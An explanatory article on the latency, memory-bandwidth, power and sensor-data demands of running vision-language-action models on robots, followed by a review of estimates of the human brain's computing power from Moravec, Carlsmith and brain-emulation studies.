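# Hardware requirements for real-time, sensor-rich AI, and whether compute scaling can meet them

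## What does real-time, sensor-rich AI ask of a computer?

Robots, self-driving cars and drones run neural networks on live data from cameras, touch sensors and motors, and they act on the output while the scene is still changing. Engineers call this real-time AI, where the value of an answer depends on when it arrives as well as whether it is right. A one-second delay in a chatbot's reply is a little annoying, but the same delay makes a robot arm miss a falling cup. Many of these machines also carry their own computer, so battery capacity, cooling and price limit its computing power.

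It is unclear whether yearly improvements in chips will be enough for real-time, sensor-rich AI. The word "compute" makes the question harder because it covers several resources, and a machine can have plenty of one and far too little of another.

### The control loop

A robot works in a loop. Sensors record the state of the world, a program turns the recording into a movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors record the result. In many recent robots the program is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. Semiconductor Engineering's *Vision-Language-Action Models Arrive*, an article from the chip designer Quadric, describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, lists of numbers that each summarise one patch of the image. A language model combines these tokens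 with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network, the action expert, then turns random numbers into a series of movements by refining them repeatedly, about ten times in the article's example.

One run of the model is an inference. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that times VLAs on robot-sized computers, splits an inference into seven stages. The neural network accounts for only three of them: encoding the images, running the language model over the tokens, and generating the actions. The other four are preparing the images on an ordinary processor, copying them to the accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, that performs many arithmetic operations in parallel), processing the output, and software overhead in between.

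*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robot learning could borrow from the nervous system, describes how a model moves a robot's motors through faster control loops. The model outputs target positions 5 to 50 times a second. A controller at each joint compares the target with the actual position and velocity, up to 1,000 times a second, and converts the difference into a turning force. A still faster loop sets the motor current. These lower loops are simple formulas that need hardly any computing, but they contain no information about the task or the scene. If something blocks the arm, the joint controller pushes harder until the obstacle gives way or a safety limit trips, whether the obstacle is a stiff drawer or a person's hand.

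Some designs add a slower layer on top. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a large model reasons at 5 to 10 Hz (times per second) while a smaller one produces actions more often from the newest images. Ordinary cameras deliver those images at 24 to 60 Hz.

Every inference starts from a snapshot, and the scene changes while the computer works, so an output that was right for the snapshot can be wrong by the time the motors receive it. Zhang and Deng put a typical VLA inference at 50 to 300 milliseconds (ms). For an object that moves steadily, the resulting position error is its speed times the delay. In 300 ms, a package on a conveyor belt at half a metre per second travels 15 cm, enough for a gripper to miss it, and a car at 108 km/h travels nine metres.

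Prediction removes much of this error. If a program can estimate the package's velocity, the remaining error comes only from unforeseen changes in its motion. If the change is a steady acceleration, the error grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the error to a quarter. Most current VLAs are poorly suited to this kind of prediction because, as Zhang and Deng point out, they receive only one frame per inference, and a still frame contains no velocity.

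People have the same problem. If a target moves while a person is reaching for it, the visual correction begins 100 to 150 ms later, according to the experiments that Zhang and Deng collect. Shorter nerve pathways allow faster responses. A limb resists a sudden stretch within about 30 ms, and the fingers tighten about 75 ms after an object starts to slip, before the person is aware of it.

### Latency and rate

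Latency is the time from an observation to the action computed from it. The inference rate is how many new outputs the model produces per second. If the computer finishes one inference before it starts the next, the latency determines the rate, and a latency of 100 ms means 10 Hz. If inferences overlap, the rate can rise without the latency falling. Jiang and colleagues calculate an extreme case in which a robot sends its images over a 4G phone connection to a distant data centre. Each output takes 273 ms, so the robot would receive fewer than four a second if they were processed one at a time. With overlapping transmissions it receives about 50 a second, but each is still based on images that are 273 ms old.

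The test that Xu and colleagues apply can mislead in a similar way. Their simulator executes one action every 50 ms, so they count a model as keeping up if it needs less than 50 ms per action. But many models output a series of future actions (an action chunk) in one inference. With 50 actions in the chunk, a model could take almost 2.5 seconds per inference and still pass. The robot would move without pausing, but it would be acting on a scene from seconds earlier.

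How quickly a robot can respond to a surprise depends on both the time between the frames its model uses and the time inference takes. If something happens just after one of those frames, the robot can't respond until the next one has been captured and processed. Without overlap, a 10 Hz system therefore begins to respond 100 to 200 ms after the event, and a 100 Hz system after 10 to 20 ms.

Jiang and colleagues use 10 Hz as their threshold for acceptable performance and 100 Hz for high performance. They chose these rates because 10 Hz is not too far below common camera frame rates and 100 Hz is above them. The thresholds are therefore conventions and don't measure what any task requires. Compared with the human figures, 10 Hz looks about right for visually guided reaching but too slow for responding to a slipping glass. A slower rate is probably enough for wiping a table.

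Average delays can mislead here too. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what goes wrong when large models run on a machine's own computer, reports delays of 10 to 40 ms that come and go with the scheduling of other programs. If a loop expects a new target every 20 ms, a 40 ms delay means two missed targets, even if the average delay is low. Sensors with different clocks add to the delay, because some software waits for the slowest sensor's reading before running inference.

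### The resources behind the word "compute"

Chip makers usually advertise arithmetic speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), but even this one resource depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, peaks at 258 trillion FLOP/s (258 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, according to specifications listed by Xu and colleagues. The peak is four times higher on coarser 4-bit numbers, and 8 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

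Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip. A VLA with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 14 GB at two bytes each, as Grover and colleagues note, and the operating system and sensor data need memory too. Thor has 128 GB, which is ample. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Thor moves 273 GB per second, against about 1,000 for the RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, and 8,000 for the B100, a data-centre chip. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical VLA with 16.7 billion parameters would not fit in the RTX 4090's memory. It would fit on Thor, but at Thor's bandwidth it would run only about twice a second.

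*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) uses a roofline model to calculate the minimum inference time of one network on two chips, Thor and the RTX 5090, a newer desktop card. For each part of the network, the roofline model takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time. The chips' nominal arithmetic speeds are close, at 250 TFLOP/s for Thor and 210 for the card, but the card has more than six times the memory bandwidth. The calculated minimum is 340 ms on Thor and 108 ms on the card. Both figures are theoretical; the median measured on the real card was 225 ms.

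Latency depends on the model, the hardware's arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and the software around them, so nobody can buy it as a component.

Power is also a constraint. The RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts and Thor 130. At those rates, a one-kilowatt-hour battery would run the RTX 5090 for under two hours and Thor for under eight, with nothing left for the motors. The electricity ends up as heat, which is hard to remove from a compact machine. Grover and colleagues cite a case in which sustained mixed work cut a chip's throughput by as much as 60 percent from its level at a cold start, so a robot that meets its deadlines in a short demonstration may miss them an hour later. The cost of a robot's own chip also can't be spread over many users, as it is in a data centre, because the chip serves one machine and sits idle whenever the machine does.

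Training a model and running it also have different computing requirements. Training adjusts the model's parameters using a huge set of examples. It happens in a data centre before the robot is deployed, and it can use many chips for weeks, with no deadline for any single answer. Running the model means repeated inferences for one robot, each with a deadline. More computing for training may well produce a better model, but often a larger one, and Jiang and colleagues find that latency grows roughly in proportion to model size. The better model can therefore perform worse on the robot because it takes longer to respond.

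Zhang and Deng doubt that scale is the main problem. They argue that robot models still fail at everyday manipulation after training on more than a million recorded movements from dozens of robots, while a child masters such tasks within seven years and with one body. They blame the design, including that robots stop learning once deployed. They present their remedies as hypotheses. If they are right that robots should keep learning after deployment, some of the computing now done in training would have to happen during the robot's working life.

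### What the sensors deliver, and what reaches the model

A 1080p colour camera produces about 187 MB of uncompressed data per second, at 30 frames a second, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels per frame and three bytes per pixel. π0, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, takes in much less data. As Jiang and colleagues configure it for a two-armed robot, its input is three images of 224 by 224 pixels, which total about 13.5 MB per second at the same frame rate. The vision encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which makes 768 image tokens per inference, plus 32 for the instruction.

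Shrinking a 1080p frame to that size discards almost 98 percent of its pixels. If the camera covers a table one metre wide, each pixel spans about half a millimetre in the original and 4.5 mm in the small version. The thinnest peg in the robot assembly tasks of *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025) measures 4 mm, so it shrinks from eight pixels across to less than one. A second camera on the wrist, close to the object, recovers some of this detail. A model that runs at 10 Hz also uses only one frame in three from a 30 Hz camera. With both the shrinking and the skipped frames, less than one percent of the 560 MB per second from three 1080p cameras reaches the model.

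Engineers accept the loss because each token takes a lot of computation. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. π0's language model has 2 billion parameters and reads 800 tokens, so each inference takes about 3.2 trillion operations. That requires 32 TFLOP/s at 10 Hz and 320 TFLOP/s at 100 Hz, the latter more than Thor's 16-bit peak. Full 1080p images from three cameras, cut into patches of the same size, would yield nearly 32,000 tokens. Reading them at 10 Hz would take about 1,270 TFLOP/s, five times Thor's 16-bit peak and more than even its 4-bit peak. This estimate leaves out attention, the comparison of tokens with one another, which requires computation that grows faster than the number of tokens. More computing power would fairly directly allow finer vision.

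Other senses add streams of very different sizes. Depth cameras measure a distance for every pixel. *RoboTacDex* (2026), a dataset of humanoid robots handling objects, records colour and depth from four cameras at 30 Hz and touch at 100 Hz. Sliwowski and colleagues left out depth because it would have made their dataset about 12 times larger. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) describes two main kinds of touch sensor. One films a soft surface from behind as it deforms on contact, often capturing detail finer than a millimetre. The other is a grid of separate sensing points, which can take readings faster. A filming sensor produces as much data as a small camera; *Hoi!* (2025), a dataset of people and robots opening doors and drawers, lists one with 640 by 480 pixels at 20 Hz. A force sensor in the wrist outputs only six numbers per reading, at 100 to 125 Hz in the recordings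 behind *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026). *DAM-VLA* (2026) reads an arm's joints at up to 200 Hz and cameras at 25 Hz.

The table gives these rates in uncompressed bytes, assuming one byte per colour value, two per depth or sound reading and four per joint or force reading.

| Sensor | One reading | Readings per second | Data per second | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K colour camera | 3,840 × 2,160 pixels | 60 | 1.5 GB | *Hoi!* |
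| 1080p colour camera | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | 30 | 187 MB | worked example above |
| Small colour camera | 640 × 480 pixels | 30 | 28 MB | *RoboTacDex* |
| Depth camera | 640 × 480 distances | 30 | 18 MB | *RoboTacDex* |
| Filming touch sensor, one fingertip | 640 × 480 pixels | 20 | 18 MB | *Hoi!* |
| Microphone | 1 value | 44,100 | 88 kB | CD standard |
| Seven joints, angle and velocity | 14 values | 200 | 11 kB | *DAM-VLA* |
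| Wrist force sensor | 6 values | 100–125 | 2–3 kB | *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* |

These sensors appear to need little of a modern memory system's bandwidth. Three 1080p cameras would use about 0.2 percent of Thor's. Yet Grover and colleagues report that some robot models fall from roughly 30 outputs a second in isolation to between 6 and 12 under a realistic sensor load. They attribute the drop to competition for memory, which the average data rate cannot explain. They say that sensor data arrives in bursts, that the hardware often gives it priority over the model, and that robot software copies it repeatedly as it passes between programs. Faster arithmetic would not fix these problems.

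The smallest data streams are often the urgent ones. A wrist force sensor produces less than a sixty-thousandth of the 1080p camera's data, but the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that slip, friction and the pressure on a plug are often invisible or ambiguous in images. It cites work in which a microphone that picks up contact sounds improved a robot's flipping and pouring. *PolyUMI* (Hayes, Krohn and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that touch and sound carried information about the task that the cameras missed. The vibrations that signal a slip run at hundreds of hertz, according to Zhang and Deng, and a model that runs at its camera's rate misses them. Running everything at the touch sensor's rate would waste computation, since most of the input would not have changed. *DAM-VLA* repeats each image from its 25 Hz cameras to match its 100 Hz force readings, so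 three out of every four images in its training data are copies.

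## How much computing would match human perception and action?

No robot yet sees, feels and handles objects as well as a person, so nobody can measure how much computing such a robot uses. Researchers have instead estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to do what the human brain does. Their estimates range from about 1e12 FLOP/s to more than 1e21. (1e12 is a 1 followed by 12 zeros, so 1e15 FLOP/s is the same as 1,000 TFLOP/s.) The robot computer Thor has a 16-bit peak of 258 TFLOP/s, more than 200 times the lowest estimate, but reaching 1e21 FLOP/s would take about four million Thors. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about which parts of the brain's activity a program would have to copy.

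### Scaling up from the retina

An early and influential estimate came from robotics. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. Moravec treats each fibre as a detector that signals a difference in brightness in one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Its work therefore comes to:

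1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

Moravec estimates that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scales this up to 1e14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain. An instruction isn't quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

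A computer running 100 trillion instructions per second would have only 1,000 per second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 times a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without simulating any of them.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would make the two figures consistent. But nobody has measured that fraction, and one in 3,000 would be about as easy to defend. Brains are extremely inefficient at some tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much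 Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a great many nerve signals in the brain but one operation on a computer.

Moravec estimated the computing needed for perception more directly, from his experience with robots. He estimated that 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road, 1,000 MIPS to get a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. The last figure came from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would take under four seconds at 10,000. The language model in π0 performs about 3.2e13 operations per second at 10 Hz, or 3,000 times as many as Moravec's object finder. π0 also has to interpret instructions and handle objects that no programmer described in advance. Still, the comparison suggests that the computing needed for perception depends heavily on how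 general the software is.

### Is the retina a fair sample?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the funder then called Open Philanthropy and examined several estimates, including Moravec's. One problem with Moravec's estimate is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, anticipates the path of a moving object, and suppresses its signals while the eye jumps from one point to another.

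Carlsmith uses two neural networks, trained by other researchers to predict the spikes (electrical pulses) that the retina sends down the optic nerve, to get a figure that doesn't depend on a list of functions. One network was trained on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with about 0.8 between repeated responses of the retina itself. It would need about 1e7 FLOP/s per nerve fibre if it predicted 2,500 fibres at once. The other network was trained on primate retinas and needs about 1e8 FLOP/s per fibre. For a million fibres, the totals are 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s, or 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue.

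These networks may well use far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires, because their designers were trying to predict spikes accurately and had little reason to limit computation. Carlsmith points out that an efficient image classifier, run ten times a second on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. The salamander network needs twice that for a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50. Naming the main object in a picture apparently takes less computation than predicting exactly what the retina will transmit about a small piece of it, which a robot doesn't need to do.

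The scaling step is also uncertain. Moravec gives the retina an area of less than a square centimetre, but another estimate that Carlsmith cites puts its volume at 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, objected to comparing volumes at all because the two tissues are built too differently, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters.

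| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the salamander network's 1e13 | From the primate network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000–100,000 times | 4e12–1e14 | 4e16–1e18 | 4e17–1e19 |
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 times | 1e12–1e13 | 1e16–1e17 | 1e17–1e18 |
| Synapses | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 1e14–1e15 | 1e18–1e19 | 1e19–1e20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

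Even with the right multiplier, the retina could be a poor sample of the brain. Signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while the rest of the brain has many feedback loops. The retina's neurons also have fewer connections, and it probably changes less with experience. These differences suggest that an average piece of brain does more computing than a piece of retina of the same size. Moravec argued the opposite, reasoning that vision is so important for survival that evolution will have packed more computation into the retina than into most neural tissue. Several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

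### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight, is a closer match for what a robot's vision software does. The classifier above sorts images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using about 1e9 operations per image. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, so a classifier would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

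To get from there to the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work, and how much more computing a network would need to match people fully. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with odd angles and unfamiliar settings. At the low end, he assumes that a tenth of the visual cortex does the work and that matching people would take ten times the computing, which gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain. At the high end, he assumes one percent of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and 1,000 times the computing, which gives 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

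Some evidence supports the comparison. Networks trained only to classify images predict about half of the explainable variation in the activity of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. But in the same experiment, the image accounted for more than 15 percent of a neuron's variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded, so much of their activity evidently depends on something other than the image. In mice, neurons that respond to images also carry signals about the animal's own movements.

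Carlsmith admits that he made up several of these numbers, and doubts that the question of shares has an answer. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The choice of task also matters a great deal. A network that locates several objects in a picture takes about 3e11 operations per image, 300 times as many as the classifier. A robot needs at least this much, since it has to know where a cup is to pick it up.

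Other researchers have used hearing in the same way. The engineer Eric Drexler took a speech recognition system that runs on 1e9 FLOP/s, assumed that people use more than a thousandth of their brain for the same task, and got 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took software that locates sounds using 1e11 calculations per second, also assumed a thousandth of the brain, and got 1e14. These shares are also guesses, and the hundredfold gap between the estimates mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two hearing tasks.

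### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives more weight to a method that adds up the work of the brain's cells. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. If their combined effect is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, which travels to its synapses with other cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses.

An average synapse receives a spike about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Many earlier estimates assumed about 100, which the brain's energy supply seems to rule out. According to one calculation that Carlsmith cites, a mean rate of only 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying synapses by spikes gives:

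1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second

In the simplest model, each of these events takes one operation, because the spike just raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse. In real synapses, the effect rises and fades over time, and one researcher allows 40 operations per spike to model this. Carlsmith allows up to 100, which brings the range for synapses to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, because most estimates of how finely a synapse can set its strength come to five bits or fewer.

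Learning might add little to this. Synapses often change slowly as a person learns, and the most common way of training artificial networks takes only about twice as much computing per step as running them. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations per spike for learning and calls this one of his largest uncertainties. The figure matters for robots if Zhang and Deng are right that robots should keep learning after deployment. The brain also signals in slower, less precisely targeted ways, including through hormone-like chemicals and the cells that support neurons. Carlsmith expects these to affect the total only slightly, even though some clearly influence behaviour.

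This count includes no operations for a synapse between spikes, so it is lower than the number an ordinary accelerator would perform. A conventional neural network uses nearly all its parameters for every token, whether or not they affect the answer. If it had 1e14 parameters, one for each synapse at the low count, a single token would take about 2e14 operations, and ten tokens a second would require 2e15 FLOP/s. With 800 tokens per inference, as in π0, the same network would need 1.6e18 FLOP/s to run at 10 Hz. To save computation as the brain does, a program would have to skip inactive connections and run on hardware that benefits from skipping them.

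### How complicated is a neuron?

The computation needed to decide when each neuron fires is harder to estimate. It may not be negligible, even though there are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation usually updates every neuron at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith compares five models of a neuron. The table shows four of them, and its last column multiplies the computation for one neuron by 100 billion. For the fifth, a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron's biology, he gives only a very loose estimate of 1e24 FLOP/s for the brain.

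| Model of a neuron | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 million | 1e17 |
| Deep network | 10 million | 1,000 | 1e10 | 1e21 |

The ReLU, the unit in many artificial neural networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The Izhikevich model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns recorded in real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. In the last row, a large artificial network imitates a single neuron.

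The totals in the table differ by eight orders of magnitude because the models differ in both the number of updates and the work per update. Hodgkin-Huxley needs about a hundred times as many updates as the ReLU, and each update takes about a hundred times as many operations. The deep network needs fewer updates than Hodgkin-Huxley, but each one takes more than 80,000 times as many operations. For a whole brain, the difference is multiplied by the number of neurons.

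The right model depends on which details of a neuron's behaviour affect what a person does. If only the average firing rate matters, something like the ReLU may be enough. If the exact timing of spikes matters, the simulation needs shorter steps. Some neurons are certainly very precise. In owls, neurons that help locate sounds respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in a sound's arrival time at the two ears, but it is unclear whether these neurons are exceptions.

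The highest figure in the table comes from a 2020 experiment in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to imitate a very detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. Such a neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can process signals before passing them on. Accurate imitation took a seven-layer network when the simulation included NMDA receptors, but a network with one small hidden layer was enough without them.

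The experiment is evidence that neurons may be much more complicated than the simple models, but it has two weaknesses. The network copied another simulation, and nobody knows how faithful that simulation is to a living neuron. The network also had to predict voltages and spikes to the millisecond, which the rest of the brain may not need. Carlsmith notes that forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane couldn't do the supercomputer's work. As a better test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the high figure.

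Counting parts can also overstate the requirement. Carlsmith applies the same method to the V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 2e10 transistors that switch about a billion times a second. Counting each switch as one operation gives 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 1e14, so the count is 200,000 times too high. The count could also be too high for the brain, which seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity. In one study, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions.

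Carlsmith takes the Izhikevich figure of 1e15 FLOP/s as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model includes more detail than the brain's tasks require. His range for neurons is therefore the same as for synapses, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

### The limit set by heat

The brain's energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on a model of the neuron. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, however good the computer, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second.

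Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, because they discard their inputs and intermediate results. An ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could perform 7e21 operations per second if each operation erased one bit, or about 1e21 if each erased eight. With today's multiplier circuits, the limit would be about 1e19.

A computer could need more operations than this limit to match the brain, because a long calculation can in principle erase nothing. Splitting a large number into its two prime factors takes many operations, but the factors contain the same information as the original number. The brain could conceivably do a lot of useful work in this way. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about the limit doubted this, and expected the brain to erase many more bits than the number of operations a computer would need to do the same tasks.

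### What 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough for

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These are subjective probabilities, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

Four Thors have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s, and one Thor reaches it with 4-bit numbers. A robot also needs only some of what the brain does. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If 1e15 FLOP/s is right for the whole brain, the visual cortex's share is 10 to 100 TFLOP/s. π0's language model already uses 32 TFLOP/s at 10 Hz, so a lack of arithmetic is probably not the main reason that π0 sees less well than a person. At the top of Carlsmith's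 range, 1e17 FLOP/s, the visual cortex's share would be 1,000 to 10,000 TFLOP/s, and a lack of arithmetic could well be the main reason.

An amount of computing can be enough without being the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a clever program might match human perception with much less arithmetic than the brain does.

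The estimate also gives no method for writing the program. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, simulating all 302 would take about 4e8 FLOP/s, roughly a millionth of Thor's peak. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models that now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm. The obstacle in this case is limited knowledge of the worm, since almost any computer is fast enough.

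Training a model can take far more computing than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 1e10 operations to classify an image, but training it took about 1e19, a billion times as many. A robot could therefore carry enough hardware to run a human-level model long before anyone could afford to train one.

The estimate also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Carlsmith's examples of human tasks include solving a software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. A person reaching for a moving target has far less time. A computer with 1e15 FLOP/s could perform 1e14 operations in 100 ms, but only if it kept all its arithmetic units busy on that one problem. Carlsmith explicitly assumes that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to do this.

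### Memory and communication

This assumption leaves out memory, a large part of the requirement. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes (TB), or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. Thor already exceeds his figure for the brain's speed, but its 128 GB of memory is about 1/800 of his figure for storage. He noted that computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS and that the brain seemed to have the same ratio, but Thor has far less memory for its speed.

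Simulations of the brain have run into the same problem. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the model in the table above, would have needed 10,000 TB of memory to store the synapses of his simulated brain. He didn't have that much, so his program recomputed the connections at every step, which saved memory but required more arithmetic.

Another measure is how quickly the brain moves signals around. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated this at between 1.8e13 and 6.4e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a standard measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. The few computers the group examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every TFLOP/s of arithmetic. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 1e16 and a few times 1e17 FLOP/s.

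The conversion from signals to arithmetic is the weak step, because it depends on how engineers chose to balance the two in a handful of machines. Carlsmith didn't vet the estimate and gives it little weight. But the signal rate can be compared with memory bandwidth without the conversion. If a computer had to fetch one byte for each signal, it would need a bandwidth of 18 to 640 TB per second. Thor has 0.27 TB per second, and the B100 data-centre chip has 8. Thor's memory is therefore between 70 and 2,300 times too slow, even though its arithmetic is within a factor of four of Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. A program that worked differently from the brain might fetch much less.

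Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of brain simulation. They report that a single GPU can now simulate an insect's nervous system, and that large clusters have run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. At the scale of a mammal's brain, they say, the main hardware limits are now memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips rather than raw processing power. No single chip can hold a model that large, so the simulation has to be split across many chips that send signals to each other.

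Their subject is emulation, which sets a higher standard than a robot needs. They define an emulation as a model that produces the same behaviour as a brain through the same internal causes. The cost depends on how deep those causes go. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated it for several levels of detail:

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
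| Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e18 |
| The cell's chemistry (its metabolites) | 1e25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall between spikes and cell chemistry, which would take 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open 17 years later, and say that only experiments can answer it. But a robot can catch a cup without reproducing the brain chemistry a person would use to catch it. The emulation figures are therefore better read as estimates of the computing needed to copy a brain without understanding it than as a requirement for robots.

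### From sensing to movement

Most of these estimates concern the whole brain or its sense of sight. For action, we can start with the amount of information that enters and leaves. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a retina receives about 36 gigabits per second and passes on about 20 megabits, so the two eyes send the brain about 40 megabits per second. π0's three small images add up to almost the same amount, 36 megabits per second at 10 Hz. This comparison makes the robot's input look richer than it is, because the retina has already removed much of what is predictable, while raw pixels are repetitive. People also point the sharpest part of their vision at whatever they are handling.

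Much less information leaves the brain than enters it. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that people's movements convey roughly 10 to 40 bits per second in the tasks where researchers have measured the rate. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The brain therefore reduces the flow of information by a factor of at least a million between the optic nerves and the muscles. Partly because the output is so small, Meister thinks people tend to overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are.

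Choosing the right movement can take a lot of computing even when the output rate is low, because a short answer can take a long calculation. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long. Its two prime factors together are no longer than the number itself, but finding them took many machines the equivalent of about 900 years of work by a single processor core. The low output rate shows only that the link to a robot's motors can be slow.

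An estimate for the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, leads to the opposite conclusion. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, some 80 percent of the brain's total. Simulating them with the Izhikevich model would take about 9e14 FLOP/s. A University of Texas simulation gives a similar result. It reproduced the function of a patch of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons at about 1e8 calculations per second, which scales up to 7e14 for the whole region, or nearly three times Thor's 16-bit peak.

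The cerebellum has about ten percent of the brain's mass and uses less than ten percent of its energy, and most of its neurons have few synapses. An estimate based on synapses or energy would therefore assign it a modest share of the brain's computation. A few people have no cerebellum, and some of them reportedly have normal or nearly normal intelligence, though their control of movement can be impaired.

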